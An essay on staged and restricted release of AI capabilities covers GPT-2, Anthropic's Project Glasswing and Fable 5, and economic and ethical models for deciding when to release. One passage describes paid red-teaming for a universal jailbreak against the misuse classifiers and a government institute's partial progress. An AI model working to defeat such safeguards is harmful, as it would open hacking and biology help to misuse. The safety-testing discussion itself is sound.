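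Four outside research groups studied the model. One, at Cornell University, asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of 10. The second-largest version scored 6.72 and the largest 6.91, and OpenAI gave this small gain as a reason to release the largest. But the third-largest version had scored 6.07, and the largest version's gain over that was more than four times as big. Staged releases therefore need a comparison with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous version.

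Another group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI released the full model anyway, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In August OpenAI had said that a partner's findings or malicious use could change its plans, but it never said how serious either would have to be. It also couldn't have reversed any stage of the release, because anyone could download each version.

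By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, one independent researcher announced that he would publish his own copy in defiance of OpenAI. Leaks can end a staged release even sooner. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked 12 days after its developer first offered it, on hosted servers only.

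### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a much more tightly restricted release of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the independent developer Willison (2026) quotes the company as saying that its previous model had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Willison noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but he thought the risks were credible and the restriction a reasonable trade-off.

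The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. All of them were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and promised to report publicly within 90 days. It said that wider access would depend on new safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs, but it didn't say what test those safeguards would have to pass or what would make it withdraw the partners' access.

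Anthropic published its first report on *Project Glasswing* on 22 May, after 45 days. It wrote that the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that several partners were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated as serious, and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were serious.

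Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. The number was low partly because many reports were recent, and maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic may also have missed some patches that maintainers released without an announcement. But maintainers were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

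The shortage of people to check and fix flaws has continued. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard, which gave these totals on 2 November for flaws of every severity:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real in that check | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 reported without an outside check | 5,087 |
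| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic produced nearly all of these figures itself. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026), a researcher at VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, compared them with Anthropic's list of individual findings. He found that the list contained 202 fixed flaws when the dashboard's count was 421. Of the flaws that both Anthropic's model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. A great many of the flaws were certainly real, but it is less clear how many were dangerous.

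### The general release of Fable 5

On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. One week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone and described its safeguards as robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted how quickly the company had moved from a handful of users to the public. The safeguards may well have been almost finished on 2 June, but Anthropic had never published the standard they had to meet, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the evidence had improved or Anthropic had lowered the standard.

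The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that scan requests for signs of misuse. When they detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and admitted that some of these requests were harmless. The Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same model without the restrictions on hacking. Both models have been available since, except for a suspension of less than three weeks following a US government order on 12 June.

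Before the release, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a "universal jailbreak", a trick that reliably defeats the safeguards. They found none in over 1,000 hours. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with one success for every 330 hours of effort, and criminals around the world can easily spend longer than that. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every jailbreak, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

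### What the release could and couldn't show

The clearest security lesson from the limited release was that AI had made flaws much easier to find than to fix. It was useful to learn this while only about 50 organisations had the model, and Anthropic responded by shifting its support from finding flaws towards fixing them.

It is harder to say whether the restricted release prevented any attacks. VulnCheck counted 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI by mid-2026, of which attackers had used 14. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that this rate of 1.3% is about the same as for other flaws. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports that Glasswing's findings had led to 126 published entries and one confirmed attack. These figures are mildly reassuring, but they leave out any flaws that criminals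 found with AI and kept secret, and there was no comparison group to show how many attacks would have happened without the restriction. Attackers also got faster. Half of the flaws they used had a first confirmed attack within 80 days of disclosure, compared with 120 days a year earlier.

Anthropic did not design the release to study effects on jobs. Fable 5 is general-purpose, and the payments company Stripe reported that the model took one day to make a change across 50 million lines of code that would have taken a team over two months. To learn how such work by a model affects employment, researchers would have to follow software teams for a year or more and record whom they hire and whether junior engineers still learn to do the work themselves. The general release came only nine weeks after the first restricted one, and the partners were mostly large organisations working on security.

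The release did reveal one effect on institutions. Anthropic learned from maintainers' complaints that they were overloaded, but it published no measure of the hours they spent or of how many gave up. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, was already spending hours a day on reports made with AI before Glasswing began. Mythos later reported five flaws in curl, and only one was a real vulnerability. If such work drives volunteers away over the next few years, important software could become less secure even though AI has found thousands of its flaws.

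Long-term use will also be hard to study from the company's records. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos-class models for 30 days, then deletes nearly all of it, and has promised to use it only for safety. This protects privacy, but nobody can use these records to find out whether a person came to depend on the model over two years. Researchers would need volunteers for long-term studies, and the best time to recruit them is before they have used the model.

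### Using the time to adapt

Even a limited release that teaches the developer little can be worthwhile if other people use the time to prepare. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability without changing the capability or who has it. They divide it into three kinds, which for voice cloning might look like this:

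- avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly, for example when telephone companies block callers who fake their numbers;
- defence makes harmful use less likely to succeed, for example when families agree on a password;
- remedy limits the damage after the harm has begun, for example when banks freeze and return stolen money.

Bernardi and colleagues argue that controlling the models themselves will become less effective over time. Training a model like GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later one company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, more developers can build a given capability, and some will release it without safeguards. Users can also remove or evade safeguards, and safeguards block useful as well as harmful work. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want society to keep identifying risks, choosing responses, and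 checking whether those responses succeed. They recommend staged release because it allows more time for this.

How much time a limited release allows depends on the developer's lead. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three to twelve months, an open model as capable as Mythos Preview would appear between July 2026 and April 2027. On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would reach that level within six to twelve months. OpenAI's Astra model met the company's own threshold for critical hacking ability by 1 September, less than five months after the Mythos announcement.

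Maintainers can't clear the backlog in that time. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws around the end of August and 629 on 2 November, an increase of roughly 100 a month. At that rate, patching the other 4,458 reported flaws would take more than three and a half years, and Anthropic has tens of thousands of possible flaws that no outside firm has checked. Some of the reports are wrong or unimportant, and AI may speed up the patching, but a patch protects only the people who install it.

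This test weakens the argument for using the interval but does not refute it. A few months is enough to fix the worst flaws in the most important software, and companies that control their own code can act quickly. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for business customers, those customers used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws. A few months is also enough for hospitals to set up a call-back line, but it is far too short to retrain a profession or pass most laws. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

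A developer can make better use of a short lead by warning people before the limited release starts and paying for the work the release creates. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations and offered $100 million worth of free usage of Mythos Preview. Patches came slowly, so giving maintainers a larger share of the money would probably have improved security more.

### Experiments on people who didn't volunteer

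The philosopher Ibo van de Poel thinks that introducing a new technology is an experiment on society, whether or not anybody plans it as one. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), he calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. Prediction helps, but surprises are still likely, so some effects will become known only once the technology is in use. He concludes that the people responsible should introduce it gradually and deliberately, under ethical rules like those for medical research.

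The best-known of those rules is informed consent, and van de Poel explains why it doesn't transfer well. Nobody can identify everyone a new technology might affect. Requiring each person's agreement would let one person veto something that greatly benefits everyone else. And people can't give informed consent to risks that are still unknown. He therefore derives sixteen conditions from four broader principles of medical ethics.

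| Principle | Conditions for a responsible experiment |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning about the risks first; monitor the effects while protecting privacy; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain risks as far as is reasonable; scale up deliberately; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; don't undermine society's resilience |
| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits; divide responsibilities clearly |
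| Respecting autonomy | Inform the people involved; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let those people influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Justice | Exclude vulnerable people, protect them further or make sure they particularly benefit; share risks and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or compensate for it |

Democratic approval replaces individual consent. A majority could still impose unfair risks on a few people, so the conditions on influence, withdrawal and justice are meant to protect those people.

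These conditions are hard for a developer to meet when it tries out voice cloning in a region where anyone who answers the phone could be affected. The developer could inform people by letter, ask an elected regional council for approval, and let anyone register a phone number that the app will refuse to call. But registering would protect people only from calls made through the app. A fraudster can record the output and play it over another line, so nobody can fully opt out of the risk of fraud. The developer would have to rely more on the other conditions, for instance by keeping the trial small and repaying anyone who loses money to a cloned voice.

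Project Glasswing did well on some of the conditions. Anthropic started small, expected a clear benefit, and could switch the model off. Maintainers had some influence, since they could choose to receive reports without waiting for an outside check. But they couldn't opt out of the new situation, because a flaw in their software is dangerous whether or not they read the report. Billions of people use the software, and no body that represents them approved the project. Anthropic discussed it with US officials, who don't answer to users in other countries.

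Workers may also have little choice. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to AI at work. An employee whose company adopts an AI system can often withdraw only by leaving the job, so a fair workplace trial would need to let people refuse without penalty.

Van de Poel treats each condition as a duty that stronger moral reasons can override, and he expects people to revise the list with experience. That is sensible for a framework covering everything from nuclear power to sunscreen, but it makes it easy for a developer to decide that its own product deserves an exception. The ability to stop is probably the hardest condition to justify waiving. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* points out that people usually run experiments in a way that lets them stop if the effects are bad. By that standard, publishing a model's weights is a poor experiment,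 however closely the developer monitors the results, because the developer can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

### Releasing in one place at a time

If a developer releases a capability in different places at different times, the places still waiting can serve as a comparison group. Facebook's early rollout is a good example, though the company wasn't trying to run an experiment. Facebook began in 2004 and opened to the general public in 2006. In between, it gradually spread to some US colleges before others, as the American Economic Association's *Social media and depression* describes.

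*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined these arrival dates with data on students' mental health. It used *difference-in-differences*, a method that compares the change at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that had not. In an invented example, the share of students with depression rises from 20% to 24% at the first group and from 20% to 22% at the second. The second group's rise of 2 percentage points is an estimate of how much the first group's share would have risen without Facebook, so the estimated effect of Facebook is the remaining 2 points of the first group's rise.

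Facebook's arrival made students' mental health worse. *Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health* (Todesco, 2022) reports increases of 9% in depression and 12% in generalised anxiety disorder. More students also said that poor mental health had harmed their academic work. The likely cause was that students compared themselves unfavourably with others.

If researchers had instead given Facebook to one student in a hundred, they might well have missed this, because those students would have found hardly any classmates on it to compare themselves with. Comparing whole colleges also captures effects on students who never joined.

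The method assumes that mental health would have changed by the same amount at both groups of colleges without Facebook. This could be wrong if, for example, the colleges that got Facebook first were also becoming more competitive. The comparison also ends when the last colleges get Facebook, so the study can't measure the effects of ten years of social media use. The study appeared in 2022, too late to help anyone decide how Facebook should expand.

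An AI developer could make a staggered release a better experiment by collecting data on every region beforehand, choosing their order at random, and agreeing with outside researchers on what to measure. With six waves three months apart, the first regions would have the capability for 15 months before the last ones got it. The number of regions needed depends on how small an effect the assessors want to detect. Releasing by region would suit an AI tutor that school districts adopt one at a time. For voice cloning, the developer could stagger the release by language instead, since a voice that speaks only Polish is of little use for deceiving people in Portugal.

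Anthropic could have done something similar when it added 150 organisations to Glasswing. If it had drawn lots to give half of them access in June and half in September, it could have compared how many serious flaws each half still had at the end of the summer, since attacks would have been too rare to compare. Making a power company wait would have left it less protected in the meantime, but if Anthropic couldn't have supported all 150 at once, a lottery would have been a fair way to choose who went first.

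The biggest practical obstacle is competition. A 15-month rollout lasts longer than the estimated lead over open-weight models, so people in the waiting regions would probably get a similar capability from another source before it finished. A company acting alone could still run three waves a month apart, which would reveal sudden effects such as a jump in fraud or a flood of work for schools. Several developers would have to follow the same schedule to detect slower effects, such as students writing worse without an AI tutor after having one for a year.

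## Deciding whether to release, test further or withhold

Trials, forecasts and limited releases rarely settle whether a capability is safe. Decision-makers have to weigh the harm of releasing something dangerous against the loss from holding back something useful, and judge whether another test would reveal enough to justify running it. Economists have modeled this choice in several ways since 2023. Their models differ on how fast to release, mainly because they use different assumptions about how people discover harm and whether a release is reversible.

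### A choice in two periods

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) imagine a single developer with a new AI system. In the short run, the developer can offer the system to everyone or only to a test group. In the long run, it can offer the system to everyone or withdraw it. A test may reveal how harmful the system is before the long-run decision. A larger test group makes this more likely but exposes more people to harm.

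Each additional user slightly increases the expected harm to every person in the population, and the external harm per user is the sum of these increases. Society should release the system immediately only if that sum is no larger than the user's net benefit, which is the system's value to the user minus any harm it does to that user.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a voice-cloning app is worth $50 per period to each user. Its external harm has a 20% chance of being mild, at $10 per user per period, and an 80% chance of being severe, at $160. The expected harm is 0.2 × $10 + 0.8 × $160 = $130 per user per period, which exceeds the benefit by $80. Releasing the app immediately to 100 million users would cost society an expected $8 billion per period.

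The developer has a different incentive because it can charge users the full $50 but, in the model, suffers only as much of the external harm as any other person. With 100 million people, its share is about a ten-thousandth of a cent per user, so it would release the app immediately even if it agreed that the harm was probably severe. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that developers are more optimistic than society, which widens the gap.

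### How large the test group should be

When immediate release is a bad idea, a test can still be worthwhile. In the model, the best number of people to include is

μ₁ = min{[αΛN/κ]^(1/(1−α)), 1}κ

where:

- μ₁ is the number of people in the test group;
- N is the number of people in the population;
- κ is the smallest group that is certain to reveal how harmful the system is;
- α, which is below 1, describes how the chance of learning rises with the size of the group: a group of μ₁ people has a chance of (μ₁/κ)^α, so a low α means that even small groups reveal a lot;
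- Λ is the expected long-run gain per person from deciding with better information, divided by the expected short-run loss from each test user, after weighting the two periods by their importance.

The "min" stops the group from growing beyond κ, since more people would add harm without adding information.

For the voice-cloning app, there is a 20% chance that a successful test shows the harm to be mild. General release would then gain $40 per user, so the expected gain is $8 per user. Each test user costs an expected $80. If both periods matter equally, Λ is 8/80 = 0.1. With α = 0.5, κ = 10 million and N = 100 million, αΛN/κ is 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.5. The exponent is 2, so the best test group is 0.5² = 0.25 times κ, or 2.5 million people.

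The table compares that group with smaller and larger ones.

| Test group | Chance of learning | Expected cost of the test | Expected gain later | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 625,000 | 25% | $50 million | $200 million | $150 million |
| 2.5 million | 50% | $200 million | $400 million | $200 million |
| 5.6 million | 75% | $450 million | $600 million | $150 million |
| 10 million | 100% | $800 million | $800 million | 0 |

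Each extra test user costs the same but adds less to the chance of learning than the one before. The model leaves out the fixed costs of running a test. If setting up this test cost more than $200 million, withholding the app without testing it would be better.

If the test is uninformative, the original estimate still stands and the developer should withdraw the app. A company with a product to sell may be tempted to treat such a test as a pass.

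κ is probably the most uncertain number. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in phone calls, may become certain to show up only when everybody has the capability. κ then equals N, and by the same formula a test on 250,000 people has a 5% chance of revealing anything, so a small test mostly postpones the decision.

### Why a tax on harm falls short

Economists usually propose taxing an externality so that whoever causes the harm pays for it. Suppose the developer has to pay for the actual harm after it happens, either $10 or $160 per user. If the developer shares society's beliefs, it expects to pay $130 per user and makes the choices society would want. But a developer that believes mild harm is 80% likely expects to pay only $40. It would release the app to everyone, expecting a profit of $10 per user where society expects a loss of $80.

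A company also can't pay more than it has. If the tax can't exceed the $50 the developer earned from each user, even a developer with society's beliefs expects to pay only 0.2 × $10 + 0.8 × $50 = $42, so it would release the app at once.

The regulator could instead charge $130 per user in advance, based on its own estimate. This prevents an immediate general release, but the optimistic developer now runs too large a test. The developer thinks a successful test has an 80% chance of clearing the app for sale, so its own Λ is 0.4 and it would include all 10 million people. To correct this, the regulator would have to charge optimistic developers more. But it can't observe what a developer believes, and every developer would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

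Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour a required test followed by approval. The regulator either allows general release or limits the first period to a test group of the best size. Once the results are in, it either approves general release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. The regulator doesn't need to know exactly what the developer believes, because any optimistic developer will use the whole test group it is allowed. In the model, this policy produces the best possible outcome for society.

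"Best" here means best according to the regulator's beliefs, which is the most debatable part of the argument. If the optimistic developer is right about the app, the regulator is withholding something useful from nearly 100 million people and may never discover the mistake. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that companies can capture their regulators and that compliance can be expensive. They also accept that liability works well if developers know much more about the risks than regulators do, the two sides mostly agree, and courts can collect the damages.

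A developer may be more worried about its model than any regulator is, because it has watched the model in internal tests. It can then choose a smaller test than the regulator allows. Guerreiro and colleagues point to Project Glasswing as a case of a developer restricting release partly to learn about the risks. When they first presented their work, many people thought it implausible that a company would do this.

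The case for approval is at least as strong when users misjudge the harm to themselves. Suppose a companion chatbot seems worth $50 to its users but does $20 of harm by making them dependent. Users will pay up to $50 if they don't know about the harm, but only $30 if they do. The developer loses nothing while the harm stays hidden, so it has no financial reason to look for it.

### Learning by waiting or by using

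*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) concludes that society should adopt a powerful new technology gradually. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may prove disastrous, and some sectors that have switched will then be unable to switch back. Every year without a disaster is evidence that none is coming, even if nobody is using the technology. Each sector should therefore wait until the risk of disaster is low enough given the damage that sector could do, so the least dangerous sectors switch first.

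Their numerical example starts with a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster comes after 20 years on average, half of the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it, and the damage in each is one to five times the sector's output. If no disaster occurs, the estimated risk falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years. By their formula, even the first sector should wait about 18 years, partly because the example assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old.

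If the new technology grows at 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. The more productive technology should take longer to spread partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. Fast growth also makes the distant future a larger part of the total benefit, so a few years' delay matters less.

Private firms would adopt sooner than this because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, a social media company could profit from AI that spreads disinformation, even if this was disastrous for democracy. A simple tax can't correct the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-risk sectors adopt freely while barring the most dangerous ones until later.

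Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, questions the assumption that people can learn about a technology's harm without using it. If harm shows up only in use, people learn nothing about it by waiting. Suppose a system is worth $50 per user in each of two periods, but there is a 40% chance that it is harmful and does $150 of harm per user in each period it is used. The expected harm in the first period is $60, so general release loses an expected $10 per user in that period. But release also shows whether the system is harmful, and if it is, society can stop using it. The 60% chance that it is harmless and worth another $50 in the second period adds an expected $30. Immediate release therefore gains an expected $20 per user over the two periods.

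If society learned nothing from using the capability, release would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below a third. Learning from use raises that limit to a half, provided society can reverse the release.

If adoption can't be reversed, society shouldn't adopt the system at all when the chance of harm is the same 40%. At a 35% chance, everyone should adopt the system if adoption is reversible, but only about 46% of possible users should if it isn't.

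Gans compares these cases with a world in which nobody learns anything. In the table, an optimist is someone who expects the benefits to exceed the harm even before any learning.

| How people learn about harm | Effect on early adoption if it is reversible | Effect if it is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Faster | Slower for optimists; can be faster for pessimists, who may start small in order to learn |
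| By research that doesn't require use | None | Slower for optimists; none for pessimists |

The disagreement is therefore partly factual. Waiting makes sense for harms that researchers can detect in a laboratory, but it reveals nothing about harms that appear only in use. Gans gives the example of schools, where generative AI may demotivate students at first but later give them new ways to learn, so a short study could make a useful tool look harmful.

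The decision also depends on how likely a test on a small group is to detect harm. In Gans's model, the chance of detecting harm equals the share of society that adopts the technology, so a test on 2.5% of people would have a 2.5% chance of detecting it. In the worked example above, a group of the same size had a 50% chance. The higher figure is closer to the truth for harm to individual users, because a trial with a few thousand people can detect fairly common problems. Gans's assumption is more realistic for changes in how a whole society behaves, but it supports fast release only if people can undo those changes, which they often can't.

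### Limits that change with the evidence

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that everyone sees the test results. But a developer often learns things about its system that the regulator doesn't. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, ask what a regulator should do if it has no idea what the developer might learn, or how quickly. They look for the policy whose worst possible result is least bad.

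One proposal is to charge the developer a fixed fee for taking part, impose no further tax up to a limit, and forbid expansion beyond it. The developer can expand freely below the limit, so it will also stop voluntarily if it discovers something alarming. The regulator can trust that decision because developers generally want to go further than regulators do, so if even the developer wants to stop, the regulator would too.

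The firm stop guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism", where the developer is confident enough to continue but a regulator with the same evidence would stop. This arises naturally when harm comes as a rare disaster, because each month without one makes the developer a little more confident, until one happens. Under an ordinary tax that rises steadily with development, the possible loss to society has no upper limit.

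A fixed limit holds up useful work when the developer's evidence is good enough to convince the regulator too. Koh and Sanguanmoo would therefore let the limit move, but only in response to changes in the regulator's own beliefs, because a developer that could raise the limit by reporting good news would always report good news. For example, if a voice-cloning company wanted to expand from 2.5 million users to 10 million, the regulator could look at banks' fraud records and commission its own survey of people who had received calls. A regulator without the staff to do this would have to keep the original limit, however safe the app was.

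The policy is deliberately cautious because it protects against the worst case. A regulator with a good idea of what developers are likely to learn might do better with a more complicated rule.

### The cost of waiting

Self-driving cars show how much harm caution can do. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, who compared policies for introducing the cars across 500 possible futures. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016.

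In one scenario, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver. They improve to about 90% safer by 2035, and 40 years after their introduction they account for 80% of the miles Americans travel. By 2070 they have saved an estimated 1.1 million lives. In another scenario, regulators wait until the cars are nearly perfect, which delays sales until 2040. People then adopt them faster, but by 2070 the cars have saved an estimated 580,000 lives, about 520,000 fewer than in the first scenario.

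Releasing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives over the long term in every future that Kalra and Groves examined. It also saved more over the short term in "nearly all conditions", according to a passage of their report quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

Two assumptions matter a great deal here. The first is that driving makes the cars safer, so cars that stay off the road improve slowly. The second is that regulators know the cars are 10% safer when they approve them, although Kalra said that nobody had an accepted way to measure this. She also warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and thought the right time to allow the cars on the road was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband ran a self-driving car company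 and said this had no influence on the report.

Misjudging the safety of self-driving cars would do fairly little harm while few are in use. If they covered 1% of all miles and turned out to be 10% more dangerous than human drivers, they would cause about 37 extra deaths a year. At 80% of all miles, the same error would cause about 3,000. This is a good argument for releasing the cars early but expanding their use only as crash records accumulate, a policy between the two that RAND's scenarios compare.

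The comparison is harder for most AI capabilities than for self-driving cars, where deaths are easy to count and the alternative is clearly a human driver. Voice cloning lets patients keep their voices, but it also creates a kind of fraud that hardly existed before, and no common unit measures both the benefit and the harm. Assessors should still estimate the harm from delaying release, because no record of AI harms will include a patient who loses her speech before a voice-cloning app comes out.

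### The precautionary principle

Many people would settle such cases with the *precautionary principle*, roughly "better safe than sorry". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known versions. The weaker one comes from the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Under this version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The stronger one comes from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in the United States. It holds that when an activity poses a threat, people should take precautions even before science has fully established cause and effect, and whoever proposes the activity should bear the burden of proof.

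The 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models was close to the strong version. Gans quotes its demand for safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel describes the critics' charge that the principle is either vacuous or irrational. The weak version seems to require only what sensible people already do, while the strong version seems to forbid everything, because almost any course of action could cause harm. According to the essay *Precautions & nature*, the strong version rules out regulation, inaction "and every step in between". For instance, banning self-driving cars risks the deaths that they would have prevented.

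Defenders have a decent answer to each half of the dilemma. The weak version is not empty, because companies and governments have often used uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, as happened with asbestos. It also rules out decision methods that require exact probabilities when nobody has them. Most formulations of the strong version apply only to serious threats, and the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Steel's review of cases that critics describe as excessive precaution. In many of them, governments had imposed no regulation, and most of the others involved mild, easily reversed measures, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin.

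This history supports correcting the tendency to respond too slowly to harm. It gives weaker support for a general ban on products with uncertain risks, because past measures were mild, which kept the mistakes from doing much damage.

Some philosophers turn the principle into an exact rule called *maximin*, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Releasing the voice-cloning app gains $40 per user if the harm is mild and loses $110 if it is severe, while withholding it gains and loses nothing. A developer following maximin would therefore withhold the app, and would do so even if the severe loss were only $1, which is absurdly cautious.

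The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions: nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, the decision-makers care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, the other options could have unacceptable results, and those results are realistic. A model that might help somebody start a pandemic could meet all four, although people who expect it to cure diseases would dispute the second. Voice cloning fails the second condition because restoring a patient's own voice is a large gain.

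A different rule, *minimax regret*, also takes missed benefits into account. Regret is the difference between an option's payoff and the best payoff available in the same circumstances. Releasing the app leads to a regret of $110 if the harm is severe, and withholding it leads to a regret of $40 if the harm is mild. The rule is to pick the option with the smaller maximum regret, which again means withholding the app. But if the severe loss were $30, minimax regret would lead to release, while maximin would still lead to withholding.

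For most capabilities, the precautionary principle can sensibly be read to mean that uncertainty justifies requiring a test, and that the burden of proof should grow with how severe the possible harm is and how hard it would be to undo. This is stricter than the version in the Rio Declaration, but it allows a developer to release a useful product whose remaining risks are small or easy to correct.

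### When the harm comes late

The model of Guerreiro and colleagues assumes that short-run harm equals long-run harm on average, so an early estimate may be too high or too low but isn't systematically too low. This assumption matters a great deal for long-term risks, because early estimates probably are systematically too low for harms such as dependence on a chatbot or the loss of a skill. A six-month test could find almost nothing even if the harm after five years was severe.

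In the voice-cloning example, a successful test always distinguishes mild harm from severe harm. Suppose instead that the test missed severe harm half the time because the harm developed too slowly to detect. A clean result would then raise the chance of mild harm only from 20% to 33%. The expected harm would still be $110 per user, well above the $50 benefit. A clean result would justify release only if the test missed severe harm less than about 9% of the time.

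Before assessors treat a test that found no harm as grounds for release, they need some evidence of how often similar tests miss harms that develop slowly. They can get it by following participants in earlier trials for years, or by checking whether early measurements predicted later harm from similar products. Without this evidence, it is often better to keep testing the same people for longer than to add more people.

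### When the test itself could do lasting harm

A test is useful because people can act on what it reveals. Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don’ts of Regulating AI* (2024), which describes an earlier version of the same model, notes that the technology behind ChatGPT is already part of so many open-source applications that withdrawing it would be nearly impossible. Guerreiro and colleagues deal briefly with irreversible release by giving the second period no weight. The regulator then has no reason to test, and allows only systems whose expected benefits are at least as large as their expected harm.

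Sometimes only part of a release is irreversible. Suppose the people who test the voice-cloning app will keep using it whatever happens, but the developer can still refuse to sell it to anyone else. If we extend the example to this case, a test is still worthwhile, but the best size for the test group falls from 2.5 million people to about 600,000, and the net gain falls from $200 million to about $100 million.

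A leak is a more serious problem. If somebody copies the model during the test and everyone gets it permanently, the expected loss is $8 billion in each period. The original test had a net gain of only $200 million, so a leak with a probability of just over 1% would make the test a mistake. The Stable Diffusion leak showed that a developer should be very sure of its security before relying on a test to keep the decision open.

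In the model, harm rises in proportion to the number of users, which is reasonable for nuisance calls but wrong for a pandemic, which a single user could cause. If each user had a one in 10 million chance of causing a catastrophe, a test on 2.5 million people, or 2.5% of the population, would have a 22% chance of causing one. Testing such a capability on ordinary users would be reckless. The developer should learn what it can from laboratory work and a few vetted experts, as Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption about learning allows, and withhold the capability if that is not enough.

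### When rivals release anyway

All of these models are hard to apply when several companies are close to the same capability. Withholding a harmful app still benefits society unless a rival is certain to release an equally harmful one, although a developer may argue that withholding is pointless because a rival will sell one anyway. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a rival soon offers the same users an equally harmful app. Withholding then prevents an expected loss of $32 per user instead of $80, so the case for it is weaker.

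The argument for release is stronger if the developer's version is safer than its rival's. If a rival is about to sell an app that copies anyone's voice without asking, a version that checks consent could reduce the total harm by drawing customers away from the rival. But it would do little about fraudsters, who would choose the rival's app. A developer that makes this argument should show which users would choose the safer version instead.

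If each company expects the others to release a new capability, all of them may release it, even if each would prefer that nobody did. A regulator can prevent this by applying the same rule to every company, but only within its own country. Guerreiro and colleagues model a single country and say that harm across borders makes international cooperation essential. An agreement would be easiest to reach while few companies have the capability, and hardest once it is available as open weights.

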